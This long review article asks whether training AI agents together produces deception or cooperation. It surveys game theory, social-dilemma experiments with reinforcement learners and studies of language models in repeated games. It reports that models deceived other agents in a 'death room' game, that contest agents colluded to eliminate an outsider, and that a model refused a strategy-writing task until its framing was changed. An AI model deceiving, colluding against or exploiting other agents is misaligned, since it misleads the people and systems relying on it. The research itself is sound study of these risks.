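# Does Training AI Agents Together Produce Deception or Cooperation?

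## What counts as deception, cooperation and a default

In multi-agent training, several machine-learning programs learn in a shared environment, where each one's reward depends on what the others do. This method has produced champion game players and trading programs, and developers now apply it to agents built on large language models. An agent can do well by helping the others, exploiting them or misleading them. Biologists have long debated a similar question about people. Under the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, social intelligence evolved mainly through competition within groups, by manipulation, deception and alliances. Under the rival cooperative-culture accounts, human intelligence evolved mainly through learning from others, shared goals and group norms.

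### Agents, rewards and learning

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and picks actions. It may be a program that plays a board game, a robot, or a language-model agent, which uses a large language model to make decisions and write messages. An agent's policy sets how likely it is to take each possible action in every situation. A reward is a number that the agent receives after acting. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the agent's reward over time.

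In *Deception in Social Learning*, Chelărescu (2021) defines the quantity to maximise as the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the r's are successive rewards and γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, so an agent has no reason to keep another agent's goodwill. At γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps later still counts about a third as much as an immediate one, so an agent that betrays a partner can lose more in future rewards than it gains from the betrayal.

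When several agents learn at once, the best policy for each depends on the policies of its co-players (the other agents in the game), which keep changing. Independent learning, the simplest approach, ignores this difficulty. Each agent maximises its own reward and treats the others as part of the environment. Chelărescu notes that this can work in practice but comes with no guarantee, and learning may become unstable or fail altogether. In self-play, an agent trains against current or past copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call this effect critical to the success of superhuman systems such as the Go program AlphaGo.

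### Three payoff structures

How much an agent can gain by misleading another depends on how their rewards are related. Game theorists show this relationship in a payoff table. One player chooses a row, the other chooses a column, and each cell lists both players' payoffs, with the row player's first.

In a common-interest game all agents receive the same reward. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want to avoid a crash, and care about nothing else:

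| | Keep left | Keep right |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Keep right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Agents can harm each other without deception or a conflict of interest. Two drivers who both want to avoid a crash gain nothing by misleading each other, but they can still crash if they choose different solutions that are equally good. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, to make way for emergency vehicles. One copy learned the American rule (pull right) and the other learned the Indian rule (pull left). The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

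In a zero-sum game the payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so whatever one player wins the other loses. Suppose a hider picks one of two rooms and a seeker searches one:

| | Hide in room A | Hide in room B |
|---|---|---|
| **Search room A** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Search room B** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The hider and the seeker have nothing to cooperate about, and any false belief the hider can plant helps it. But deceit can help only so much, because a seeker who tosses a fair coin and ignores everything the hider does will break even on average. Equilibrium strategies in two-player zero-sum games provide this kind of guarantee. Hammond and colleagues explain that designers can therefore build a strong competitor without considering whom it will play against.

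Most dealings between people, firms or their software are mixed-motive: interests partly overlap and partly conflict. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed the best-known example at the RAND Corporation in 1950. In the story that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a prosecutor separately offers two prisoners a deal under which each is better off confessing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both kept silent. With the payoffs that the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma* uses, the game looks like this:

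| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore better for the row player either way, and the same is true for the column player. If both defect, they get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each by cooperating. This argument depends only on the order of the four payoffs. When the game repeats, it also matters that two players who take turns exploiting each other average 2.5 a round, less than the 3 they would get from steady cooperation. Repetition allows reciprocity, which means cooperating with those who cooperate and withdrawing cooperation from those who defect. *The evolution of cooperation* (1981) used a mathematical model and a computer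 tournament to show that reciprocal cooperation can get started in an asocial world and resist invasion once established.

An agent defects when it takes the option that is better for itself and worse for the group. It cooperates when it acts so that the agents involved do better together than if each sought only its own immediate gain. A social dilemma is any situation, with two agents or thousands, in which each gains by defecting but all lose if all defect. Hammond and colleagues give a low-stakes example from the near future, in which an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. This is convenient for a single user, but if everybody has such an assistant, nobody can book a table.

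Cooperation between agents can harm others. Suppose the two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma are shops, and "cooperate" means keeping prices high. The shops then reach the 3, 3 outcome because customers pay more. This is collusion, which is cooperation among some agents at the expense of someone outside the group. The payoffs alone don't reveal it because the table leaves out the customers' losses.

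### Deception by intention and by function

Many philosophers define deception by the deceiver's intention. *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. People can deceive by staying silent or even by telling the truth. For example, a man can deceive a distrustful rival by truthfully saying that he is going to Pinsk, expecting the rival to conclude that he is going to Minsk.

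Another tradition, from the study of animal signals, leaves out intention. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to machines, defining a signal as deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that conflicts with the sender's, acts reasonably on that belief, and thereby brings the sender an actual or potential benefit. *Catch me if you can*, a study of evasive behaviour in wild mice, cites an example from earlier work. Gulls drum their feet on the ground, which produces vibrations like those of a digging mole, and eat the earthworms that flee to the surface. The gull has simply learned that food follows tapping. A reinforcement learner could learn to mislead its co-players in much the same way, without planning to deceive them.

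Experiments can measure much of the functional definition. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) includes a dialogue in which a seller who knows the true features of a house tries to persuade a buyer to see it. After each of the seller's turns, another language model estimates what the buyer now believes about every feature. The researchers then measure the distance between those beliefs and the truth, which they call belief misalignment. This measure agreed with human judgments of deception better than the existing measures they tried. One of those counted false statements, so a seller who misleads by careful omission could still score well on it.

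A speaker deceives only if it produces the listener's false belief for the sake of the benefit. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and a second to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it will trade and deny trading, which looks like deception, though the denial has nothing to do with the advantage. Varying the benefit of a false report can separate the two cases. Denying a real trade protects the profit, while confessing to a trade that never took place protects nothing. If false reports are more common when they bring a benefit, the benefit is helping to produce them. *DecepEval* (2026) applies a related idea on a larger scale, with 1,532 test cases that each come in a neutral version and a version with an added inducement, such as pressure or an incentive.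 Across nine frontier models, the inducements raised the rate of deception, even in models that seldom deceived without them.

Intention is much harder to demonstrate. The mouse researchers concede that nobody can do so in any animal or, strictly speaking, in another person. Some AI researchers treat a model's written reasoning as evidence of its intentions, but Chen and colleagues are unsure whether such text amounts to genuine intention. For trained agents, the usable definition is therefore functional. Deception is a signal or omission that leads another agent to a false belief or a mistaken act, and that the sender produces because it benefits the sender. Here "because" makes no claim about thoughts and means only that the benefit, during training or in the situation at hand, helps explain why the signal or omission occurs.

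Counting omissions as deception changes the numbers considerably. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which four agents choose among three rooms with food and one "death room", and only one agent knows which room is deadly. An agent alone with food scores 2, two agents who share score 1 each, and an agent in the death room loses 1. If everyone avoids the death room, the best possible scores are 2, 2, 1 and 1, because some agents have to share. If one agent enters the death room and the other three spread out, those three score 2 each. The group's total falls from 6 to 5, but the informed agent no longer risks having to share.

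The informed agent deceived in 73% of runs without being instructed to, under a definition of deception that includes keeping quiet. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 both deceived in 100% of their runs, but in different ways. The Claude model proposed the death room to another agent in 90% of its runs, while in 69% of its runs the Grok model said nothing or went along with a plan that put someone else there. If only false or misleading statements counted as deception, Grok's rate could fall a lot and Claude's only a little.

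### Open defection, bluffs and mistakes

Defection does not always involve deception. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players choose without communicating, so a defector has sent no signal. If the players can talk first, a player who promises to cooperate and then defects has deceived the other player, provided the promise influenced that player's choice. A player who announces a defection and carries it out has still been honest. In the payoff table, a defector who makes a false promise gets 5 if the partner trusts it and cooperates, and 1 if the partner does not trust it and defects.

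Bluffing is harder to classify. A successful poker bluff meets every functional condition for deception, since the opponent forms a false belief, folds, and loses money to the bluffer. But the rules allow bluffing, and everyone at the table knows this. Similarly, the philosopher Thomas Carson describes two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate their limits and expect the same in return. Neither vouches for the truth of what he says, so on Carson's definition neither is lying. If the listener disregards the statement entirely, he forms no false belief and so isn't deceived either. It seems best to treat permitted bluffing as a separate category. An agent that bluffs well has learned to mislead, but we would still need to test how it behaves where others expect honesty.

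Language models often state falsehoods that benefit nobody, and these errors are the most common source of confusion about what counts as deception. A model that invents a reference because it has no access to the real one is mistaken, even if the invention happens to please the user. Chen and colleagues would call it deception only if the falsehood became more likely as it became more useful to the model, recurred in similar situations, and demonstrably changed what the receiver did. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) uses inconsistency to distinguish deception from error. A hallucinating model consistently gets the answer wrong, while a deceptive one answers correctly in one context and falsely in another where the falsehood serves some end. The paper asks each question in a direct and a reversed form to cancel out any preference for one answer, such as "yes".

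### Ability and disposition

An agent may be able to deceive but rarely do it. Hammond and colleagues distinguish capabilities from dispositions, which they compare to character traits, and note that a disposition to deceive might appear only after the ability has developed. Tests often measure just one of the two. If a prompt gives a model a goal it can achieve only by deceiving, success shows only that the model can deceive. Shkolnikov makes this criticism of well-known experiments in which newer models were better than older ones at inducing false beliefs, because the experimenter had supplied the reason to deceive.

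Evidence about an agent's disposition to deceive has to come from situations where it could also be honest. Abdulhai and colleagues tested models with and without instructions to deceive. Models given harmless-looking goals deceived in about 26% of dialogue turns, and instructions to deceive raised deceptiveness by as much as 31% over the baseline. In the death-room game, the informed agent could also reach the top score by disclosing what it knew and coordinating. Three OpenAI models of the same generation had deception rates ranging from 6% to 90% in that game, and within a model family the rate did not fall as capability rose. It is hard to attribute such wide differences between closely related models to ability. A low rate is also hard to interpret, because an agent that never deceives may be unable to, may have had nothing to gain, or may be disinclined.

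### Three meanings of "by default"

The claim that AI agents deceive or cooperate "by default" can mean three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

"Default" may refer to agents that start from scratch. A designer gives a neural network random starting weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour), a reward and some co-players, then trains it only to maximise the reward. The network starts with no habits or language, so its behaviour must come from the game, the learning rule and the co-players. *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* lists criteria for deceptive signalling, including that the signal belongs to the sender's normal repertoire and occurs outside its usual context. Agents with no shared signals have no usual context to depart from, so some informative signalling has to develop before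 any agent can profit from deceiving others through messages.

"Default" may also refer to what a pretrained language model does before any training with other agents. Such a model has learned from human writing that includes promises, betrayals and rules of conduct, and it can lie or keep its word in a game it has never seen. The rates from Four Bridges and DecepEval come closest to this meaning, although developers train commercial models further after pretraining. Shkolnikov cautions that the model may be reproducing a strategy from its training text or acting out a role set in the prompt, so a deception in a new game is weak evidence that the model devised it independently.

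The last meaning of "default" is how that same model behaves after it has trained with others. This meaning bears most directly on whether training agents together makes them deceptive, and it requires comparing the model's behaviour before and after that training. If a model misleads its partners in 40% of games afterwards, the training made it more deceptive if it started at 10%, but more honest if it started at 60%.

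## Why agents that each maximise their own reward learn to defect

Small neural networks trained from scratch by independent learning usually end up defecting in social dilemmas. Each network's reward leaves out how its actions affect the others, so it can learn to defect without a hostile goal or foresight. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, defecting earns a network more reward whatever the other player does.

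### Two learners and one payoff table

Many of the early experiments used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate, Q, of the reward that will follow each action in each situation. The agent observes the situation s, takes an action a, receives a reward r, finds itself in a new situation s′ and corrects its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The bracket holds the prediction error, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, minus what the agent had predicted. The small number α sets how far each error moves the estimate. In deep Q-learning, a neural network produces the estimates, and training adjusts its weights. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but on a fraction ε of its moves it picks at random to keep trying the alternatives. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*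 explains that, with two actions, the agent still picks the lower-valued one with probability ε/2.

Suppose two such agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the co-player cooperates with probability q whatever the learner does. Cooperating earns the learner 3q on average. Defecting earns 5q + 1(1 − q) = 4q + 1, which is 1 + q more. This gain is 1 against a co-player who never cooperates and 2 against one who always does, so a more cooperative co-player increases the gain from defecting.

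At the start both agents move at random and average 2.25 points a round. Each agent's reward estimates drift towards 1.5 for cooperating and 3 for defecting, so both begin to defect more. As q falls, both estimates fall too, but the estimate for defecting stays higher. With ε = 0.1, each agent ends up cooperating on only 5% of rounds and earning about 1.15 points a round. Without the random moves it would earn 1. Both agents end up worse off than when they moved at random, although each made the better choice for itself at every step.

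Algorithms that directly adjust the probability of cooperating have the same problem. If the learner cooperates with probability p and its partner with probability q, the learner's expected reward is 4q + 1 − p(1 + q), so lowering p always raises it. Switching from defecting to cooperating lowers the learner's expected reward by 1 + q, between 1 and 2 points, and raises the partner's by 4 − q, between 3 and 4 points. The pair would gain from the switch at every value of q, but the learner's update doesn't take the partner's points into account.

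### Why repeating the game is not enough

When the same two agents play repeatedly, cooperation can earn an agent more reward than defection. Suppose one agent plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. With a discount factor of 0.9, the other agent gets a total of 30 points by always cooperating, about 26 by alternating between defection and cooperation, and only 14 by always defecting. Two tit-for-tat players are therefore in equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

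Constant defection by both players is also an equilibrium. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* lists four kinds of symmetric equilibrium for players who remember only the previous round: both cooperate, both defect, both alternate, or both use "equalizers", strategies that hold the co-player's average payoff fixed. Learning may never reach a cooperative equilibrium, even when one exists.

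An independent learner can discover that cooperating earns more reward only if its partner already rewards cooperation and punishes defection. At the start of training, the partner is a network with random weights, which does neither systematically. The partner's q is then roughly the same whatever the learner does, so defecting has the 1 + q advantage in every round. Once both agents mostly defect, one that tries cooperating alone gets 0 instead of 1. With ε = 0.1, both will cooperate in the same round by accident about once in 400 rounds, so they have very little experience of earning 3 each.

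An agent's estimates are also hard to keep accurate because its partner is learning too. An estimate formed while the partner cooperated half the time is out of date once the partner cooperates only one round in twenty. When the agent corrects the estimate and changes its play, the partner's estimates go out of date in turn.

Sandholm and Crites (1996) separated these difficulties experimentally in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They set Q-learners against tit-for-tat and against other Q-learners, and varied how much history the agents received, whether they stored their estimates in a table or a recurrent neural network, and how long they explored. All of them learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, so Q-learning could produce cooperation when a fixed partner made it worthwhile. All of them struggled against another learner. Agents with longer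 histories, tables and longer exploration did best, which suggests that such learners tend strongly towards defection but don't always defect. Later experiments with pairs of Q-learners produced both cooperation and defection.

Agents can still learn to defect when they have more memory. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) gave agents the entire history of a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents that trained only against another learner ended up in mutual defection (averaged over ten random starts), but training with a varied pool of partners led them to cooperate. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) also start from the finding that standard algorithms end up defecting, and report that a single reciprocating partner can change this.

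### Gathering and Wolfpack

In a payoff table, cooperating and defecting are each a single move, but in most real dilemmas an agent has to learn how to do either one over many steps, with a limited view of what is going on. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, built two simple video games that work this way and trained a pair of independent deep Q-learners in each.

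In Gathering, agents collect apples worth 1 point each. They can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice leaves the game for a set time. Firing earns no points, so an agent benefits only by getting the apples to itself, and the researchers counted frequent firing as defection. They trained the agents for 40 million steps, varying how fast the apples grew back and how long players stayed out. Agents fired more often when apples were scarce or time-outs were long.

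To test whether Gathering was a social dilemma, the researchers paired peaceful agents from the rich worlds and aggressive agents from the poor ones in every combination, and entered the average rewards in a two-by-two table. Most of the dilemmas they found were Prisoner's Dilemmas. An agent had reason to defect both to take all the apples from a peaceful rival and to avoid being the peaceful one facing an aggressor.

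In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger for a joint capture than for a solitary one. Defecting here means hunting alone. Wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was higher or the distance for sharing the reward was longer. They either met first and then set off together, or one wolf found the prey and waited for the other.

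The team then left the games alone and changed the agents:

| Change to the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Larger neural network | More firing | Less lone hunting |
| Less discounting of later rewards | More firing | More lone hunting |
| Larger store of past experience | Less firing | Less lone hunting |

Agents with larger networks defected more in Gathering but cooperated more in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the skills involved. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and in Wolfpack, hunting as a pair is harder than hunting alone. In both games, the larger network was better at learning the harder behaviour. A small network that behaves peacefully in Gathering may therefore just be bad at hitting its rival, and neither result supports a general rule that more capable agents are more selfish or less selfish.

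Weighing the future heavily makes cooperation worthwhile in the tit-for-tat example, but in Gathering it surprisingly made agents more aggressive. This is probably because removing a rival brings a reward only later, when the agent can collect apples undisturbed. When apples grew back faster than a single agent could pick them, though, even agents that cared about later rewards stayed peaceful.

### A shared stock of apples

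With more agents, the damage can build up over time, as when fishing boats empty a lake. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) put twelve independent learners on a map where apples grow back only near other apples. At each step, an empty spot has a 10% chance of producing an apple if more than four apples are nearby, 5% if there are three or four, and 1% if there are one or two. If there are none, nothing grows there again until the next episode.

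A single agent on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, so the task was within these networks' ability. Twelve agents learning together went through three phases. In the first, which lasted roughly 900 episodes, they wandered and ate what they found, and the stock of apples stayed healthy. In the second, they became good at harvesting and stripped the map, often by the middle of an episode. At the lowest point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random. This is the same decline as the fall from 2.25 to 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in a much more complex setting.

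The harvest recovered from about episode 1,500, eventually to slightly above its original level, but not because the agents had learned restraint. They could fire a beam that removed another agent for 25 steps, and when apples became scarce they discovered that this left more for the shooter. As they fired more often, fewer agents were active at once, so the apples could grow back. When the researchers switched the beam off, the agents used up the apples much faster.

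In another version only one of the twelve agents could fire. It took over a small territory, kept the other eleven out and harvested it sustainably, while they generally exhausted the rest of the map. On maps with walled areas that were easy to defend, rewards became more unequal, and the first agent to learn to keep others out could hold its lead for a long time.

Perolat and colleagues conclude that trial and error may sometimes be enough to sustain a shared resource, without agents negotiating or reasoning about other minds. But in their own payoff analysis, after 3,000 episodes, an agent earned more by using the beam than by not using it, however many others used it. The group as a whole would have done best if seven agents had abstained, so a social dilemma over the beam had replaced the one over the resource.

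### How trained agents treat strangers

In these experiments, the agents meet only the co-players they trained with. Self-driving cars, by contrast, must share the road with human drivers and rival fleets, and one maker's cars may be a small minority or the majority. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to introduce a test suite for social behaviour. Researchers train a population of agents in a game world, then place its members among agents they have never met. The trained agents are a minority in some tests and the majority in others. Another test fills the game with copies of one agent to see what would happen if everyone behaved that way. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), an expanded version, also requires agents to cope with strangers without further training.

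The 2021 study trained three learning algorithms on 21 games, for a billion steps each. Each algorithm had a selfish version and, except in the purely competitive games, a prosocial version whose agents shared their rewards during training. One game, Clean Up, closely resembles the apple problem. Berries grow only if somebody cleans a river, but cleaning earns no reward and everyone can eat the berries. Only the prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random. Even selfish agents that trained directly against the test partners did badly, because the game required cooperation.

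Across the suite, though, the prosocial agents scored lower than the selfish ones. In two coordination games, they did about as well as selfish agents during training but scored close to random among strangers. Removing selfishness from the reward meant they had only met cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. However, the main score counted only the tested agents' rewards. Leibo and colleagues also found that the strangers' rewards were higher on average when they played with prosocial agents.

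A public contest in 2023 made the same weakness in the scoring much clearer. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 23 teams reached the final, which used 51 unseen scenarios in four games. Eight teams beat the best earlier result. The winner wrote rules by hand for each game, including a way of telling teammates from strangers, instead of training its agents. Teams whose own agents scored well often left the strangers with little. In one recorded episode, two agents from the same team colluded, eliminating the only outsider and then dividing the territory between them.

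Learning is not the only cause. The problem was worse among the hand-written entries than among the trained ones. The contest ranked teams only by their own agents' rewards, so human designers responded to an incentive much as the apple-pickers did. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) later estimated the entries' abilities from their performance in scenarios with different social demands. The top entries were more likely to score well where cooperation was unnecessary, and some low-scoring entries were better at cooperating. In 2024, Trivedi's team called Melting Pot an unsolved problem. A successor contest, described in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), tested language-model agents instead.

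Recent training scores in Melting Pot are harder to interpret. *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026) compares several algorithms on a normalised scale, where its own best method scores 100 and the weakest scores 0. In Clean Up, an independent learner scored 84.4, close to the 86.2 of a related method that pools information during training. This is a good result for independent learning, but the scale is relative, and because the agents played with familiar partners, the scores don't show how they would treat unfamiliar ones.

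### Where the argument stops

The tendency to defect comes from the payoffs together with the learning rule, and changing the payoffs can remove it. The two drivers, for example, both want to avoid a crash. If the other driver keeps left with probability q, keeping left earns q and keeping right earns 1 − q, a difference of 2q − 1. Unlike 1 + q, which is always positive, this difference is negative when q is below 1/2. Each learner therefore does best to copy whatever the other does more often, so learning to earn more tends to lead both drivers to keep to the same side.

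In *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017) trained two deep Q-learners to play the video game Pong. As they changed the scoring to increase the incentive to cooperate, the players moved from competing to collaborating, even though each still learned only from its own rewards.

Agents with shared interests can still fail. In the 2021 Melting Pot study, no algorithm learned the collaborative cooking games. In the 2026 comparison, the independent learner that did so well in Clean Up scored only 30.7 in a cooking game, against 96.9 for the method that pools information. In both studies the agents failed to coordinate, as did the language models trained on different traffic rules.

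None of these experiments shows agents learning to lie. The agents defect openly, as when they use beams to remove rivals in Gathering and the apple game. The experiments also tested only networks trained from scratch. The 1 + q calculation would apply equally to a language model rewarded only for its own score, but such a model would not start from random moves.

Some Melting Pot games leave room for deception without words. In one, players gather rock, paper or scissors items before they confront each other, and a player who sees what a rival is collecting can prepare a counter. The rival could therefore mislead that player by collecting rock in plain view and switching to something else later. You could not tell from the final score whether a win came from this kind of feint.

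## What language models bring, and what further training does to it

A language model already has social habits when it plays its first game against another agent. During pretraining it learns to predict the next word of human writing, including textbook chapters on game theory. Post-training then rewards answers that people judge helpful and harmless. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a set of human-like social norms, which small networks trained from scratch do not have.

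Most experiments measure these habits with the model's weights fixed. A program gives the model the rules, the payoffs and the moves so far in a prompt, and the model replies with its next move. The model can therefore adapt only to what is in the prompt.

### Repeated games with fixed weights

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play the Prisoner's Dilemma for 100 rounds against opponents who cooperated at random with a fixed probability. They prompted each model to get as many points as possible in the long run. Constant defection earns the most against these opponents, because they don't react to the other player's moves. All three models still tended not to defect first. Llama 2 defected almost always when the opponent cooperated less than 40% of the time, and switched fairly abruptly to cooperation when the opponent's rate was between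 60% and 70%. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 20% to 40% of rounds even with hostile opponents. Llama 3 cooperated in less than 30% of rounds unless the opponent cooperated every time.

Some of this apparent kindness came from misreading the game's history. Against an opponent who always defected, Llama 2 learned to defect within about ten rounds. When its prompt contained the whole history, it then drifted back towards cooperation and was cooperating fully after round 50. When the prompt contained only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting.

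In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) paired GPT-4 for ten rounds with a partner who defected once and then cooperated for the rest of the game. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection. Defecting against this partner earned it 10 points a round instead of 8, but the pair's total fell from 16 to 10. When told in the prompt that the partner would defect only once, GPT-4 defected in every round. When told that other players sometimes make mistakes, it started cooperating again.

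Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies, then turned these into programs that played 1,000-round matches. Each model wrote 25 strategies for each of three attitudes: aggressive, cooperative and neutral. The neutral strategies come closest to a default, and they behaved almost exactly like the cooperative ones. GPT-4o's neutral strategies cooperated with each other in 99% of rounds, while its aggressive strategies cooperated with the neutral ones in 28%. Neutral and cooperative strategies usually cooperated first and then roughly followed tit-for-tat. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy when the story was about academics hiding findings from a colleague, but the refusals stopped when the researchers moved the story to commercial engineering.

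Those models are now several generations old. de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, ran a 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma with Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. The partners followed scripts. A generous partner always rewarded cooperation and was lenient about defection, while an extortionate one cooperated just often enough to keep the model cooperating, and took the larger share. The three models together cooperated in 91% of rounds with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. They also cooperated more with partners who had a good reputation. Their overall rates were very similar, but their behaviour in the last round was not:

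| Model | Cooperation over all rounds | Last round with a generous partner |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 57% | Always cooperated |
| Gemini 3 | 52% | Depended on the partner's reputation and facial expression |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | Always defected |

In the last round, a defector no longer has to fear retaliation. De Melo and colleagues point out that anyone who knows which model an agent runs on could plan for this.

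Some models cooperate even when reciprocity cannot work. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, told open models that their partner would change from round to round. People in comparable experiments cooperate 28.5% of the time on average, but several models exceeded 80%.

### Cooperation that cannot pay

A model may cooperate in response to the incentives or out of a fixed habit, and the two can look identical when copies of one model play each other. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) distinguished them with a game in which the incentives vary. Six players start with 40 units each and play ten rounds. In each round, every player adds 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool. If the pool ends up below 120 units, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p.

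If every player gives 2 each round, the pool reaches exactly 120 and each player keeps 20. If nobody gives anything, each player keeps 40(1 − p) on average. These payoffs are equal at p = 1/2, so the group does best by giving nothing when the risk is lower and by just meeting the target when it is higher. At p = 0 there is no catastrophe to prevent, so every contribution is wasted.

The team tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Four of the five gave about an equal share at every positive level of risk, and four gave something even at zero risk. Replacing words such as "disaster" and "must" with neutral ones didn't change this. Most models gave less at zero risk when told that only their own cash payoff mattered, but only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from giving little at low risk to giving a fair share at high risk. In separate questions, several models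 correctly identified which strategy paid more at each level of risk, yet they kept contributing the same amount. Similarly, in an earlier test by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 could predict that a partner would alternate between two options but did not adjust its own choices.

In another condition, five scripted partners never contributed. One player can give at most 40, so the target was out of reach, but none of the models settled on giving nothing. This is hard to reconcile with how sharply the models in de Melo's experiment reacted to extortionate partners. The models were different, and Huynh's team chose cheaper ones that companies might use in large numbers, including versions of Qwen and Grok without a reasoning mode. The games were also different. A model can respond to a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma with tit-for-tat, which appears many times in its training data, but the shared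 pool has no equally famous strategy.

### Do reasoning models cooperate less?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In a repeated game, this can lead them to make the same mistake as independent learners, which is to treat the opponent's behavior as fixed when it depends on their own earlier moves. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared three small open reasoning models with two instruction-tuned ones in 30-round games against generous and extortionate scripted opponents. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-8B treated the chance that the opponent cooperates, p, as fixed. It compared an expected payoff of 3p for cooperating with 4p + 1 for defecting, and defected.

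Jung and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt reminding the model that maximising the immediate payoff may not give the highest total over the whole game. Qwen3-8B's cooperation rate had been 53 percentage points higher with generous partners than with extortionate ones. The reminder widened the gap to 80 points, mainly because the model kept cooperating with the generous partners. Evidently the model could reciprocate but had been considering only the immediate payoff. The reminder had no effect on the instruction-tuned model. On average, the instruction-tuned models treated both kinds of partner alike, and one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, cooperated more often after a partner had exploited it than after mutual cooperation.

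Other results go against the idea that reasoning makes models selfish. In one-round games with no information about the partner's reputation, the reasoning models in Jung's study cooperated 60% of the time and the instruction-tuned ones only 20%. De Melo and colleagues found that newer reasoning models cooperated with generous partners in 91% of rounds, compared with 74% for Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. In their "harmony game", where cooperating is the best move whatever the partner does, the newer models cooperated every time and the older ones only about 60% of the time. Some of the older models' defections in the Prisoner's Dilemma may therefore have come from misunderstanding the game.

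These results don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the newer models also differ in size, training data and safety training. When de Melo's team cut the newer models' thinking budgets, those models still beat the older ones in the harmony game, so at least part of the improvement probably comes from training rather than deliberation during play. So far, reasoning models seem to respond more to their partners and to the payoffs. Whether they cooperate more or less seems to depend on the partner and on how far ahead they calculate.

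### Memorised games

The Prisoner's Dilemma is common in the text that models learn from, so a model might cooperate because it recognises the game. Renaming the game may not prevent this. Willis and colleagues hid the dilemma in stories such as a trade negotiation, with no game theory terms, and both models still produced standard game theory strategies. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4o also recognised a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from its description. The study then flipped the payoffs so that the usual cooperative opening no longer suited the game. GPT-4o's rate of first-round defection rose from 0 to 70% when it answered directly, but only to 35% when it reasoned first. Reasoning seems to have given it more opportunity to justify the familiar answer. A smaller model, Mistral-Nemo, hardly changed its play.

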